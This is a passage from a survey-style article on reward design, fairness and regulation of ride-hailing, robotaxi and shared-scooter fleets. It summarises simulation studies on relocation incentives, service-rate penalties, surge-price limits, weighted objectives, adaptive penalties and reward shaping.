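Shou and Di expect selfish drivers to reach a poor equilibrium unless someone changes their pay. *On the Relocation Game of Ride-Hailing Platforms with Non-Atomic Drivers* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows that some markets do need subsidies, but in others drivers' own moves already achieve what the platform wants.

*When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) reports a case in which selfish drivers did better than obedient ones. The study simulated 500 drivers in Manhattan, using a language model to make each driver's choices so as to maximise that driver's net income. The platform offered drivers money to relocate under one of two policies. Under the reactive policy, it offered moves to places where it had just lost requests. Under the anticipatory policy, it used a demand forecast and offered a move only if it expected the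 move to earn back its cost.

Under the anticipatory policy, driver income, platform profit and the share of riders served were 10–12% higher with selfish drivers than when every driver obeyed. The platform made few offers to pay drivers to move, so obedient drivers sat idle in quiet zones while selfish ones left unpaid. In fleets with at least 100 selfish drivers, each of these unpaid moves added 0.82 to 1.40 trips to the city's total. Under the reactive policy, each added only 0.13 to 0.27 trips, because the platform was already moving more drivers and the extra moves mostly took fares from other drivers.

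Wang and Fielbaum also tested what happens when drivers know the platform's rules, which a European Union directive requires platforms to explain. Drivers then accepted about 75% of offers instead of about 20%. Under the reactive policy, the platform lost 3.7% of its profit because it now paid for moves that drivers had been making for free. The share of riders served changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points under either policy.

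Drivers may come to use language models like these as assistants, although the models' behavior doesn't show how people behave. If drivers do use them, Shou and Di's assumption of rational drivers will become more realistic, and badly designed payments will do more harm.

### Sharing income among drivers

A platform can raise total fares while some drivers earn very little. Sun, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Long-Term Efficiency and Fairness in Ride-Hailing*, trained 500 simulated drivers with an objective that includes the worst-paid one:

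maximise the smallest value, over all drivers i, of (1 − λ) × income of i + λ × total income

When λ = 1, the reward depends only on the total, and when λ = 0, it depends only on the lowest income. Training uses the worst-paid tenth of drivers rather than the single lowest earner, because one driver's results are too noisy. If several drivers want the same order, the one who has earned least chooses first.

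Changing λ from 1 to 0 on a New York morning raised the average four-hour income of the worst-paid tenth of drivers by 26%, from $103 to $130, and lowered total fares by 1.2%, from $165,328 to $163,339. Across three cities and three times of day, the same change raised the lowest incomes by 1% to 28% at little cost in total fares, which changed by between −2.5% and +0.6%.

Better dispatch made an even larger difference. A rule that maximised fares in each two-minute batch left the worst-paid tenth of drivers with $5.80 that morning. The learned controller with λ = 1 raised this to $103, although it was not optimised for fairness, and increased total earnings by 59%.

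Under Shou and Di's distinction, this reward is used in training and doesn't change what drivers are paid. A well-paid driver has no reason to leave a good order to a colleague, so the platform would have to enforce the policy through dispatch or compensate drivers who lose income. Riders could also be worse off, because the zones are about three kilometres wide and the driver who has earned least may not be the closest. Sun and colleagues report neither waiting times nor the share of requests served.

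*HCRide* (2025) trains a dispatcher directly for both efficiency and even waiting times among riders, and treats drivers' preferences as a constraint. Compared with earlier methods, it improved efficiency by 2.02%, the evenness of waits between regions by 5.28% and within regions by 5.39%, and its measure of driver preference by 10.21%.

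## Coverage: which districts get vehicles

A robotaxi company controls its cars directly, so it can send every idle car wherever it expects the most profit. It can also set the fare in each district. Either decision can leave a district with poor service.

### Moving the cars and raising the fare

Suppose every trip takes 15 minutes and makes a profit of $15. A car that waits 3 minutes between trips in a busy district earns $50 an hour, and one that waits 15 minutes in a quiet district earns $30. A controller that maximises profit keeps moving cars to the busy district until an extra car would add about the same profit in either place. Riders' chances of getting a car can still be very different in the two districts. In the earlier example with twelve cars, a profit reward left the suburb with none.

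*Competitive Multi-Operator Reinforcement Learning for Joint Pricing and Fleet Rebalancing in AMoD Systems* (Toft, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) simulated two robotaxi companies in southern Manhattan, with hourly wages ranging from $10 to $30 across districts. Both companies' controllers moved idle cars from low-income districts to high-income ones, where demand was concentrated, and raised prices because richer riders were willing to pay more.

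Prices can reduce service even where there are enough cars. Say ten people an hour want to leave a quiet district, and each trip costs the company $3. At a fare of $8, eight of them take a robotaxi and the company makes $40. At $14, only five do, but the company makes $55. It therefore charges $14, and three more people take the bus. Nobody who orders a car has to wait longer, so the average wait and the completion rate both look fine.

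### A profitable operator in Manhattan

Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied both effects together in *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties*. They simulated one operator with 850 cars in 12 districts of southern Manhattan, using taxi records from 3 to 9 p.m. on 20 September 2013. Every three minutes, the operator's learned controller set a price level for trips from each district, up to twice the historical taxi fare, and a target share of the idle cars for that district. The controller's reward was fares minus driving costs and any penalties.

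Travellers compared the robotaxi with the bus and subway on price and travel time. Those who ordered a robotaxi switched to public transport if they had to wait more than six minutes.

Without regulation, the average wait was about half a minute, and only 2% of the people who ordered a car gave up. The mean service rate, defined as the share of all travellers who got a robotaxi, was 73%. Yet on average 26% of the districts were below Kügler and colleagues' 60% target.

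Price explains most of the missing rides. At historical fares, about 83% of travellers would have chosen a robotaxi. The controller charged 8% more on average, and 74% chose one. Of the travellers who ended up on public transport, about 95% had chosen it over a robotaxi at the price offered, and the rest had given up waiting for a robotaxi.

The shortfalls were concentrated in four southern districts with low demand and price-sensitive travellers. In two of them, more trips started than ended, so the operator would have had to send in empty cars. Better public transport does not fully explain the shortfalls. In the later hours, it was about as fast relative to robotaxis as it was elsewhere, while evening taxi fares in these districts were high relative to trip time.

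### A charge for every missed target

Kügler and colleagues then charged the operator for each district below the target in each three-minute step:

penalty = φ × (60% − service rate)

Here φ is the penalty level. At $200, a district with a service rate of 45% costs the operator $30 every three minutes.

When a district's service rate is below the target, this charge works like a bonus for each extra rider. If d people want to leave the district, serving one more raises its service rate by 1/d and saves the operator φ/d. If φ is $200, the saving is $20 in a district with 10 travellers and $4 in one with 50. The charge therefore pulls cars towards quiet districts, which hardly affect a citywide average.

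The penalty level was either fixed or set every hour by a second learning agent, the regulator. The table shows the main results for the whole six hours.

| | No penalty | Learned, average $22 | Learned, average $177 | Fixed at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Districts below target | 26% | 19% | 16% | 16% |
| Mean service rate | 73% | 78% | 81% | 81% |
| Average price (taxi fare = 100) | 108 | 98 | 96 | 98 |
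| Riders served | 16,297 | 16,584 | 16,908 | 16,798 |
| Average wait | 0.52 min | 0.51 min | 0.52 min | 0.49 min |
| Penalties paid | $0 | $1,114 | $9,230 | $9,710 |
| Operator's reward | $129,500 | $124,000 | $117,400 | $118,300 |

The operator responded mainly by cutting prices. Under the strongest learned penalties, its average price fell by 11%, while repositioning trips rose by 7%.

Those penalties reduced the operator's reward by $12,100, of which $9,230 was the penalties themselves. Profit before penalties fell by only about 2%. Travellers gained $7,300, counting fares and the value of their time. If the city collects the penalties, it and the travellers together gain more than the operator loses, though this comparison leaves out lost public transport fares and any extra traffic.

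### Fixed and learned penalties

The regulator saw only the recent service rates and its own previous penalties. It was trained to maximise

−(sum of shortfalls / 60% + λ × sum of penalty levels / $200)

where both sums cover all districts and time steps. The weight λ expresses how much the city wants to avoid high penalties.

With λ at 0.1, the learned penalties averaged $22 and scored 15.6% better than a fixed penalty of $22. Because the average penalty was the same, the whole improvement came from smaller shortfalls. Calculated from the scores, the mean shortfall was about 6.8 percentage points without a penalty, 5.5 with the fixed penalty and 4.5 with the learned ones. With λ at 0.05, the learned penalties averaged $47 and scored 10.5% better than a fixed penalty of the same size.

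The advantage disappeared at both extremes of λ. With λ at 1, charging no penalty scored best. With λ at 0.01, a fixed $200 penalty scored slightly better than the learned penalties, probably because the regulator's policy could come close to the maximum but not choose it exactly. A learning regulator therefore helps a city that wants to keep penalties low, but not one that is willing to charge $200 everywhere.

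The operator's lower reward under learned penalties is harder to interpret because part of the drop may come from how policies were selected. For fixed penalties, Kügler and colleagues kept the operator policy that had earned the most reward during training, whereas for learned penalties they kept the pair of policies with the best score for the regulator.

### Rush hour and fleet size

Before 6 p.m., the unregulated operator's cars were busy at most 42% of the time, so penalties could draw idle cars into the southern districts. From 7 p.m., the cars were busy about 97% of the time, so sending one to a district meant taking it away from riders in another.

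The regulator learned to set high penalties in the early afternoon and low ones in the evening. In a typical run with penalties averaging $47, most afternoon shortfalls disappeared and most evening ones remained. During the evening peak, the four southern districts together gained only eight more repositioned cars than without regulation. Service improved in two of them and got worse in another.

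A higher target did not increase capacity. When Kügler and colleagues raised it from 70% to 80%, with λ at 0.1, the operator served slightly fewer riders and its penalty payments more than doubled, from $1,541 to $3,623.

Adding cars helped much more. At the same λ, enlarging the fleet from 850 to 1,250 cut the share of districts below the 60% target from 19% to 9%, the average wait from 0.51 to 0.17 minutes, and the number of people who gave up waiting from 418 to 97.

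The operator has little reason to buy those cars. Its reward rose by $3,200, or $8 per additional car over six hours, and the simulation leaves out the cost of buying a car or keeping it idle. Travellers gained $19,300. Toft and colleagues found a similar gap in a simulated peak hour with two competing companies. Increasing their combined fleet from 850 to 1,250 cars raised the number of rides by 42% but profit by only 4%.

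### Targets that are hard to game

An operator penalised for missing a target will look for the cheapest way to meet it, which may not be to improve service. Suppose 100 people want to leave a district, 60 order a robotaxi and 45 get one. If the service rate counted only people who ordered, it would be 75%. The operator could raise it to 100% by increasing the price until only 45 people ordered, without serving any more people. Kügler and colleagues divide the number served by all 100 people who want to travel, so the price increase would leave the rate at 45%.

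The regulator also needs a reason not to set penalties higher than necessary. Subtracting the operator's payments from the regulator's reward would not provide one, because an operator that meets every target pays nothing whether the penalty level is $20 or $200. The reward therefore subtracts the penalty levels themselves, which favours the lowest level that works.

The target still leaves a gap because it covers only the district where a trip starts. In this simulation, cars take waiting riders in order, whatever their destination. But a dispatcher that avoids trips to quiet suburbs, like that of Li and colleagues, could meet the target in every district while people struggled to get home to those suburbs.

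*The potential of governmental regulation on shared mobility-on-demand systems* (Anzenhofer, Schmidbaur et al., 2025) identifies other loopholes in rules for shared rides. German law allows a minimum pooling rate, defined as passenger kilometres divided by vehicle kilometres. If a van drives 10 km empty and then 10 km with two passengers, its rate is 20/20, or 1.0. A needless 10 km detour with both on board raises the rate to 40/30, or 1.33. The paper proposes counting only the direct distance each passenger booked, so that the detour would lower the rate to 20/30, or 0.67.

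They also tested an operator that served as many passengers as possible while meeting a strict minimum acceptance rate in each area. The minimum barely reduced the total number of passengers served, but its effect depended on how the areas were drawn. When they divided a city into quarters that each contained part of the centre and part of the outskirts, the operator could balance acceptance rates across the quarters and still serve the outskirts worse than the centre. The highest minimum the operator could meet ranged from 30% with a small fleet to 85% with a large one.

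### Limiting surge prices

Kügler and colleagues tested a limit on surge prices separately from the service targets. The operator paid a penalty for each trip it offered at more than 120% of the historical fare. At the highest penalty level, $10, the operator paid $1 for each trip it offered at 130% of that fare.

| | No penalty | $1 | $5 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers offered excessive prices | 22% | 17% | 6% | 1% |
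| Riders served | 16,157 | 16,374 | 16,652 | 16,609 |
| Requests lost to long waits | 309 | 379 | 601 | 667 |
| Operator's reward | $129,500 | $128,700 | $127,000 | $126,500 |

At the $10 level, excessive prices almost disappeared, and the operator paid only $28 in penalties. Travellers gained $6,700 in total because lower fares outweighed longer waits and lost requests.

The gains were uneven. In the afternoon, when many cars were idle, people paid less and service hardly changed. In the evening, high prices had been keeping demand close to the number of cars available. In the last hour, these prices had affected 60–75% of travellers in four districts. Lower prices pushed demand above the number of available cars, so waits and lost requests increased. Some districts were worse off at certain hours, often those where travellers were already doing badly.

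The results for the weaker penalties may also overstate how much a company would lower its prices. At the $1 and $5 levels, an operator trained without any penalty earned about $400 to $600 more than the one trained with it, even after paying the penalties on its surge prices. Kügler and colleagues suspect that large penalties early in training made the operator too cautious. A better-trained one might keep charging high prices and pay the penalty. At $10, the operator trained with the penalty earned $600 more, so lowering prices was more profitable. These differences are no larger than the usual variation between test runs.

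### When busy districts get the worse service

Busy districts can get worse service than quiet ones. In *Towards a geographically even level of service in on-demand ridepooling*, Schuller, Fielbaum and Alonso-Mora (2021) simulated shared rides in Manhattan and found the most rejected requests in the busy centre. The assignment method they used minimises passengers' delays plus a fixed penalty for each rejection, without accounting for fares or districts.

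Schuller's master's thesis at Delft, *Shared Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (2021), reports that nearly everyone got a ride in low-demand areas, while in some other areas as few as 30% did. A likely reason is that the system repositions only empty vehicles. A shared vehicle in a quiet district often picks up its next passenger before dropping off the last, so it stays occupied and isn't sent to the centre.

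Anzenhofer and colleagues found the opposite pattern in an artificial city, where the operator accepted 70% of requests in the centre and 50% on the outskirts. Their operator knew every request in advance and could choose the combination that served the most passengers. Choosing requests this way favours short trips close together. The Delft system decided as requests came in and could not easily undo a poor distribution of vehicles.

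Waits and rejections can also be worst in different places. In another simulation of shared rides, from *Near-on-Demand Mobility. The Benefits of User Flexibility for Ride-Pooling Services* (2020), long waits were concentrated in the city centre, where passengers were most likely to share. Many of the rejections were in the north-east corner, which had too few usable vehicles. A map of waiting times would have highlighted the city centre instead of the area that was short of vehicles.

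### Fairness terms in the operator's own objective

An operator that wants even service can include it in its own objective. HCRide did this with riders' waits, and Schuller and colleagues did it with rejections. One of their methods changes the penalty for rejecting a request to

usual penalty + δ × (district's rejection rate − citywide rejection rate)

where δ sets the strength of the adjustment. The more often the system has turned people away in a district, the more it costs to reject the next one there. The other method lowers the cost of trips that pick up passengers in such districts.

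Schuller and colleagues measured evenness with the Gini index, which is 0 when every district has the same rejection rate and approaches 1 when all the rejections are in one district. Rejecting everyone would also score 0, so they built a benchmark by adding artificial rejections to the ordinary system's results in the best-served districts, until total rejections matched those of the fairness method. A fairness method has to beat this benchmark to show that it does more than worsen service in those districts.

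In Manhattan, both methods made rejections more even in every test. For each fleet size, at least one setting also reduced total rejections by moving vehicles to where they could serve more people. Service and fairness could therefore both improve on what the original objective had achieved, much as better dispatch raised both trips and revenue in Li and colleagues' experiment. But the best setting varied from case to case, and a larger δ did not always make service more even.

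A fairness term of this kind works only while the operator wants to keep it. A company that cares only about profit would remove the term whenever it reduced earnings, but it cannot remove a penalty imposed by a city.

### Two companies in the same city

Competition could make regulation unnecessary if a rival serves the people whom a monopolist prices out. Toft and colleagues compared a single robotaxi company with two competing companies, each with half as many cars. Each company's controller set prices and repositioned cars to maximise its profit over an evening hour.

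| City and companies | Price (usual fare = 100) | Average wait | Rides | Share of orders served | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, one | 88 | 1.6 min | 1,274 | 76% | $12,286 |
| San Francisco, two | 64 and 67 | 1.9 min | 1,379 | 64% | $10,415 |
| Washington, one | 102 | 0.6 min | 3,860 | 93% | $16,816 |
| Washington, two | 90 | 1.7 min | 4,414 | 78% | $13,461 |
| Manhattan, one | 102 | 1.7 min | 3,528 | 80% | $18,504 |
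| Manhattan, two | 96 | 2.0 min | 3,561 | 68% | $17,481 |

Competition lowered prices and slightly increased the number of rides, but people waited longer and a smaller share of orders led to a ride, partly because lower prices attracted more orders. Competition improved access when rides are counted as a share of all travellers, as in Kügler and colleagues' service rate.

Toft and colleagues attribute the longer waits in the table to the inefficiency of splitting the fleet, but a more likely cause is lower prices, which brought in more riders than the cars could serve. In another of their tests, prices were fixed and the controllers only repositioned cars. Two companies then had about the same average wait as one in San Francisco and shorter waits in the other two cities.

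Unequal fleets weakened competition between the companies. When one company had nine times as many cars as the other, the smaller one raised its prices from 96 to 110, while the larger one charged 93.

Toft and colleagues do not report service by district for these comparisons. In their test with different wages, both companies moved cars towards the richer districts, which is discouraging. A district that is unprofitable for one company will usually be unprofitable for a similar rival too.

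### Scooters that stay where riders leave them

Operators usually move shared scooters and bikes by truck once or twice a day. Chicago has required companies to keep part of their fleets in priority areas. Tan, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested such a rule in *REALISM*, using 2022 trip records for the city's 77 community areas and three companies (Lime, Spin and Bird) with about 8,000 scooters in total.

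Placing half of each fleet in priority areas made service only slightly more even and cut the companies' net revenue by 2.6% to 4.4%. Such a rule sets where scooters must be, whether or not anyone there needs more of them.

REALISM instead gives each company a score that is added to its profit reward as a payment or a penalty. The score depends on how far the city is from its goals, how much the company contributed, and how much it earned. Tan and colleagues measure contributions with the Shapley value, which is the average of what a company adds across every order in which the companies could have joined. Suppose one company would meet 50% of demand alone, another would meet 40% alone, and the two would meet 70% together. The first company adds 50 percentage points if it joins first and 30 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 40, and the other company's is 30.

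The table compares four ways of scheduling the scooters. Unevenness adds up how far each area's ratio of trips to scooters is from the citywide ratio, so lower is better. Demand met is the average across areas.

| Objective | Demand met | Unevenness | Net revenue of the three companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 89.1% | 49.7 | $1.15 million |
| Own costs and fairness (ROCOMA) | 85.8% | 27.8 | $1.10 million |
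| Profit and the city's score (REALISM) | 90.1% | 16.3 | $1.18 million |
| Revenue and city goals, one central controller | 93.3% | 12.5 | $1.26 million |

ROCOMA, an earlier system with a fairness term in the operator's objective, distributed service more evenly than the profit-only schedulers but met less demand and earned less. It also uses a different algorithm, so the fairness term may not explain the whole difference.

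Regulation raised the companies' revenue by about 3% over the profit-only version. This is surprising because riders in the simulation never switch companies and each company moves its own scooters, so one company's choices cannot take trips from another. A scheduler that maximised profit would therefore earn at least as much as a regulated one. The profit-only schedulers must not have learned their best policies, and the city's score probably helped training, as the destination term did for Li and colleagues' drivers. Companies with better-trained schedulers might earn less by following the score.

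Another option is to let a few scooters move themselves. Tan, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Small Fleet, Big Impact*, simulated this with the same Chicago data. Each self-driving scooter was an agent that could move once an hour. At the end of the day, all the agents received the same reward, which was the share of the city's total demand that the fleet had met. Replacing 3% of the scooters (77 vehicles) with self-driving ones raised this share from 90.6% to 97.5% when the remaining scooters followed the best existing schedule. With a simple schedule based on past demand, it rose from 69.0% to 89.8%.

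Most of the benefit came from the self-driving scooters moving during the day. When they only received a better starting position each morning, the share rose to just 90.9% with the best schedule. With a simple rule that sent them to neighbouring areas without scooters, the share reached 92.6%.

This reward has no term for individual areas. The improvement reduces the unmet demand that could be concentrated in a few areas. But the 2.5% of demand still unmet is nearly twice the average area's share of the city's trips, so an area could have no service at all without lowering the citywide figure much.

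Both scooter studies also treat recorded trips as total demand in their main tests, so a place where nobody could find a scooter appears to need few. Tan and colleagues tried to correct for this in the study of self-driving scooters. Where more scooters had left an area than arrived and the recorded trips then stopped, they assumed that some people had wanted a scooter and couldn't find one, and added trips equal to about 8% of the recorded total. The correction still misses areas that never had any scooters, because none could leave them.

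## Choosing weights and setting service limits

A fleet operator usually has several aims, such as completing many trips, keeping waits and detours short, and serving every district, but a learning agent receives only one reward number after each step. The operator can combine the aims in a weighted sum, or optimize one and set limits on the others. Both methods require deciding how much of one aim to give up for another.

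### The weights in RideGym

The default reward in RideGym, the simulator of Zhao and colleagues, is a fixed weighted sum. At each step, a car receives

Σ new orders (β₁ + β₂ × distance × passengers − β₃ × expected time) − Σ earlier orders (β₄ × added time)

Expected time runs from the request to the drop-off, and added time is the delay to earlier orders. In tests with 1,000 cars in Manhattan, Zhao and colleagues set the four weights to 1.0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08.

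With distances in kilometres and times in minutes, a new order to carry one passenger on a 3 km trip that ends eight minutes after the request is worth 1 + 0.03 − 0.32 = 0.71. If the car already has two orders and the detour delays each by d minutes, the car loses 0.16d, so it gains from accepting the new order as long as d is below about 4.4 minutes. Halving β₄ would double this limit to 8.9 minutes.

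The same weights also favour short trips over long ones, even though the first two terms stand for revenue. At the simulated speed of 35 km/h, each extra kilometre adds 0.01 to the reward for a passenger travelling alone and subtracts 0.07 for travel time. After a three-minute wait, a 3 km trip yields a reward of 0.70 and a 12 km trip only 0.18. Beyond about 15 km the reward is negative, so a car scores higher by taking nobody, which yields zero, and there is no penalty when a passenger gives up. An operator who wanted to serve long trips could raise β₂, or penalise only the travel time beyond that of a direct drive.

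Service quality depends on how a dispatcher is trained as well as on the reward weights. Zhao and colleagues trained several dispatchers on this reward, using two methods of adding random choices during training. One forced matches between randomly chosen cars and orders, and the other added random amounts to the estimated values. In the evening peak, the same network assigned a car to 73.7% of requests with the first method and 87.2% with the second. A simple rule that sends the nearest car reached 78.4%, so an operator who saw only the first result might have blamed the weights.

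### Four sets of weights for a dial-a-ride service

In a dial-a-ride service, passengers book trips with time windows for pickup and drop-off, and a car may carry several of them at once. Jacobsen, Lischka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Dial-a-Ride*, trained a controller to plan such trips for electric cars, using requests taken from Uber records in San Francisco. Its reward is

completion weight × requests served − energy weight × energy − waiting weight × waiting − lateness weight × lateness

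Jacobsen and colleagues describe the waiting term as customers' waiting time, but their formula measures how long a car that arrives early waits for the pickup window to open. They tried four sets of weights with 100 requests and eight cars.

| Weights (energy, waiting, lateness, completion) | Requests served | Cars used | Average load | Energy | Early-arrival wait | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
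| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 6.1 | 1.00 | 43.4 kWh | 58 s | 0 s |
| 1, 1, 1, 10 | 100% | 6.2 | 1.00 | 48.0 kWh | 57 s | 0 s |
| 10, 10, 10, 1 | 74% | 8.0 | 1.00 | 30.4 kWh | 64 s | 0 s |
| 1, 0.1, 0.1, 1 | 100% | 5.6 | 1.82 | 46.6 kWh | 49 s | 40 s |

Only the ratios between weights matter, so the third set is equivalent to keeping the first three weights at 1 and cutting the completion weight to 0.1. Serving a difficult request then lowers the total reward, so the controller leaves 26 people behind. Lateness stays at zero because passengers who are never picked up are not counted as late. The energy saving also comes mostly from serving fewer people, since total energy falls by 30% but energy per passenger served falls by only 5%.

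Raising the completion weight to 10 could not increase the number of passengers served, because the controller already served all 100. The best plan that serves everyone is the same at both weights, so the extra 4.6 kWh is probably due to randomness in training.

The last set puts only a small penalty on lateness, and the controller begins to share rides. Jacobsen and colleagues chose these weights for their later experiments because the fleet needs fewer cars. But the reward doesn't include the number of cars, and under these weights the plan scores worse than the one in the first row. It uses more energy and has more waiting and lateness combined (89 seconds against 58). In another run with the same weights, battery and fleet size, shared rides used only 43.6 kWh. One run per setting is not enough to separate the effect of the weights from chance variation in training.

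Average lateness can be misleading, as a larger test with 250 requests and ten cars shows. A conventional search method, run for two hours, produced plans with no lateness but left 5.4% of passengers unserved. The learned controller served everyone, with an average lateness of 30 seconds, and scored 9.5% higher on the common reward.

### Trade-off curves

An operator can train policies with many different weights and compare the results instead of guessing the right weights. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every aim and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto frontier, as *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) explains. Along this frontier, improving one aim always makes another worse. With two aims, the frontier is a trade-off curve.

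A weighted sum can't always reach every point on the curve. Suppose a fleet has only three undominated policies:

| Policy | Trips per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 8 min |
| B | 52 | 5 min |
| C | 50 | 3 min |

If the score is trips − w × wait, A scores highest when w is below 2 and C scores highest when w is above 2. At w = 2, A and C both score 44 and B scores 42. B does not score highest at any weight, although it has shorter waits than A and more trips than C. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, trying all weights recovers the whole frontier when the frontier is convex, meaning it has no dents like the one at B. Recovering a frontier with dents requires a different method.

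A limit can select B directly. If the operator asks for the most trips with an average wait of at most five minutes, the limit rules out A, and B completes more trips than C. An operator could also run A on two days in five and C on the other three. The daily waits would then average five minutes, and the fleet would complete an average of 54 trips an hour, two more than with B. Alternating is better on those averages, but riders on the A days wait eight minutes.

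### One policy for many weights

Training a separate policy for each set of weights is slow. A preference-conditioned policy takes the weights as input along with the fleet's state, so the operator can change the weights without retraining.

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) applies this to traffic lights that give priority to buses. The study trained one policy and ran it at eleven settings, from no weight on bus delays to full weight. Plotting bus delays against delays for other vehicles gave a smooth curve.

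*Multi-Objective Order Dispatch for Urban Crowd Sensing with For-Hire Vehicles* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2023) presents a ride-hailing dispatcher of this kind. Its cars also carry sensors that measure things like air quality, so the platform wants them spread across the city, but fares draw them to the centre. The dispatcher takes the platform's weights on fares and sensing as inputs, and each car then chooses its own orders.

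The sensing reward rises with the number of cars that pass through an area, but each additional car usually adds less than the one before. If twelve cars serve two districts and each district's reward is the square root of its number of cars, sending all of them to one district scores 3.5 and splitting them equally scores 4.9. Diminishing returns make the equal split the best choice. No bonus per trip could do this in the earlier example with a centre and a suburb. A reward for coverage would still have to count riders served, since a car that drives through a district without stopping serves none of its residents.

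Adjustable weights also make testing harder because a policy that behaves well at one setting may behave badly at the next. In San Francisco, pickup waits tripled somewhere between Tang and colleagues' 4:1 and 8:1 weights.

### A limit with an adaptive penalty

Some limits need no weight. Jacobsen and colleagues' controller can't choose a move that would overfill a car or leave it without enough charge to reach a charging station, because the software removes such moves from the list of options first. This works when a single move breaks the rule. A rule such as "at most 5% of requests may be late" depends on thousands of moves together, so the software can't enforce it by removing individual moves.

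Tang and colleagues handle this rule with a penalty that adjusts itself. Their reward is

−(weighted increase in the two waits) − λ × (late share − tolerance)

The late share is the fraction of matches or pickups that take longer than a set time, and λ (lambda) is the penalty weight. After each step, the program updates the weight:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (late share − tolerance))

With a tolerance of 5%, a step size of 0.5 and a starting weight of zero, three steps might go as follows.

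| Late share | Excess over tolerance | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | +10 points | +0.050 | 0.050 |
| 12% | +7 points | +0.035 | 0.085 |
| 3% | −2 points | −0.010 | 0.075 |

One good step lowers the weight only slightly, which is sensible because service may have improved only because of the penalty. If the late share stayed at 3%, the weight would reach zero after eight more steps and stay there. Without a floor at zero, the weight would turn negative and the reward would increase with lateness.

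In Tang and colleagues' training, λ started near zero, rose while too many requests were late, and then settled in a narrow band. They explain that if raising λ lowers the late share, the late share equals the tolerance at some value of λ, and the updates push λ towards that value from both sides. The step size must not be too large. For example, if raising λ by 0.1 lowers the late share by two percentage points, a step size of 0.5 closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each update. With a step size above 10, each update would overshoot by more than the last.

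The argument holds only if some policy can meet the limit. If there are so few cars that 20% of requests are late whatever the controller does, λ rises by 0.075 at every step and reaches 75 after 1,000 steps. The penalty then outweighs the rest of the reward. The argument also requires the late share to fall smoothly as λ rises. With the three policies above, and a limit on the average wait instead of the late share, the controller would jump between A and C as the weight crossed 2, and it would meet the five-minute limit only on average across the two policies.

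People must still set the tolerance for an adaptive penalty and decide how long a request can take before it is late. The penalty also works only during training. Tang and colleagues' controller doesn't take λ as an input, so raising λ after training has no effect. If demand grows and 12% of requests become late, the company has to train the controller again. Tang and colleagues compare tolerances by average wait rather than by the share of late requests, so their results don't show whether the controller kept to each limit in the test periods.

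*HCRide* sets a similar limit for drivers. In Shenzhen, a short-sighted dispatcher gave drivers orders that conflicted with their preferences in 18.2% of cases. HCRide trains with a limit of 15%, which requires a relative cut of about 18%. Two learned dispatchers that ignored preferences shortened riders' waits but had little effect on these conflicts. One reduced them by 3.3% and the other increased them by 2.3%.

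### What a limit on late requests leaves out

A late share measures what fraction of requests are late, but not how late they are. If requests count as late after ten minutes, the late share is 5% whether five riders in a hundred wait 11 minutes or an hour. Once a rider has waited ten minutes, the penalty gives the controller no further reason to pick them up quickly. The controller may even score better by sending the next car to someone who has waited nine minutes. The ordinary cost of waiting in Tang and colleagues' reward counteracts this, but has less influence as λ grows.

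The traffic-light study reports the average delay of the worst-delayed 10% of vehicles other than buses, a measure that would help here. If the next five riders wait nine minutes each in both of the cases above, the longest-waiting 10% of riders wait an average of 10 minutes in the first case and 34.5 minutes in the second.

The late share also doesn't show how late requests are distributed across the city. If 90 requests come from the centre and ten from a suburb, and five of the suburb's requests are late, the citywide share is 5% even though half of the suburb's riders are late. A separate limit for each district, with its own λ, would prevent this. But in a district with ten requests an hour, each late request changes the share by ten percentage points, so the penalty would vary randomly unless the program averaged the share over a longer period.

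Cancellations can make a bad service appear to meet the limit. Suppose 8 of 100 requests are late. If four of those eight riders cancel and the platform drops them from its records, the late share falls from 8% to 4 out of 96, or 4.2%, and the service passes. Riders who give up should therefore count as late, or the controller will learn that losing impatient riders is as good as serving them on time.

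### Faster learning toward the same goal

Designers also add terms to a reward that are meant only to help training. In potential-based reward shaping, the designer chooses a function Φ(s), called the potential, that estimates how good each state is, and replaces the reward r for a move from s to s′ with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An action then earns something at once if it leads to a better state.

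*Timing the Match* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used this method to fix the controller that had learned to hold requests forever. Its potential, Φ, is the negative of the total pickup time riders would face if the platform matched everyone now. The paper doesn't discount later rewards (γ = 1), and on the last step of an episode it replaces Φ(s′) with the potential of the first state.

Suppose matching two waiting riders now would mean a total pickup time of 12 minutes. The controller holds them for one step, a closer car becomes free, and the total drops to seven minutes. This example leaves out the small penalty for the time the riders spend unmatched.

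| Step | Original reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the riders | 0 | −7 − (−12) = +5 | +5 |
| Match them | −7 | 0 − (−7) = +7 | 0 |
| Last step, nobody waiting | 0 | −12 − 0 = −12 | −12 |
| Total | −7 | 0 | −7 |

The controller now receives five points for choosing to wait, which saved five minutes. It no longer receives a large penalty for making a match, the penalty that had taught the first version to avoid matching. The last step adds −12, which returns the total to −7. That −12 depends only on where the episode began, so no action can change it.

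In five training runs, the controller with reward shaping settled after about 600 episodes for single rides and about 1,000 for shared rides, and it scored better than matching at fixed intervals.

Because the potentials cancel over an episode, shaping doesn't change any policy's total reward or the ranking of policies. It can therefore remedy only failed optimisation, not a wrong objective. With an 8:1 weight on the matching wait, the best policy would still be to match everyone immediately, and shaping might help the controller learn it sooner.

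A bonus that doesn't cancel out can change the ranking. Li and colleagues' destination term is such a bonus because it doesn't subtract the same measure for the place the driver left.

### One adjustable weight at DoorDash

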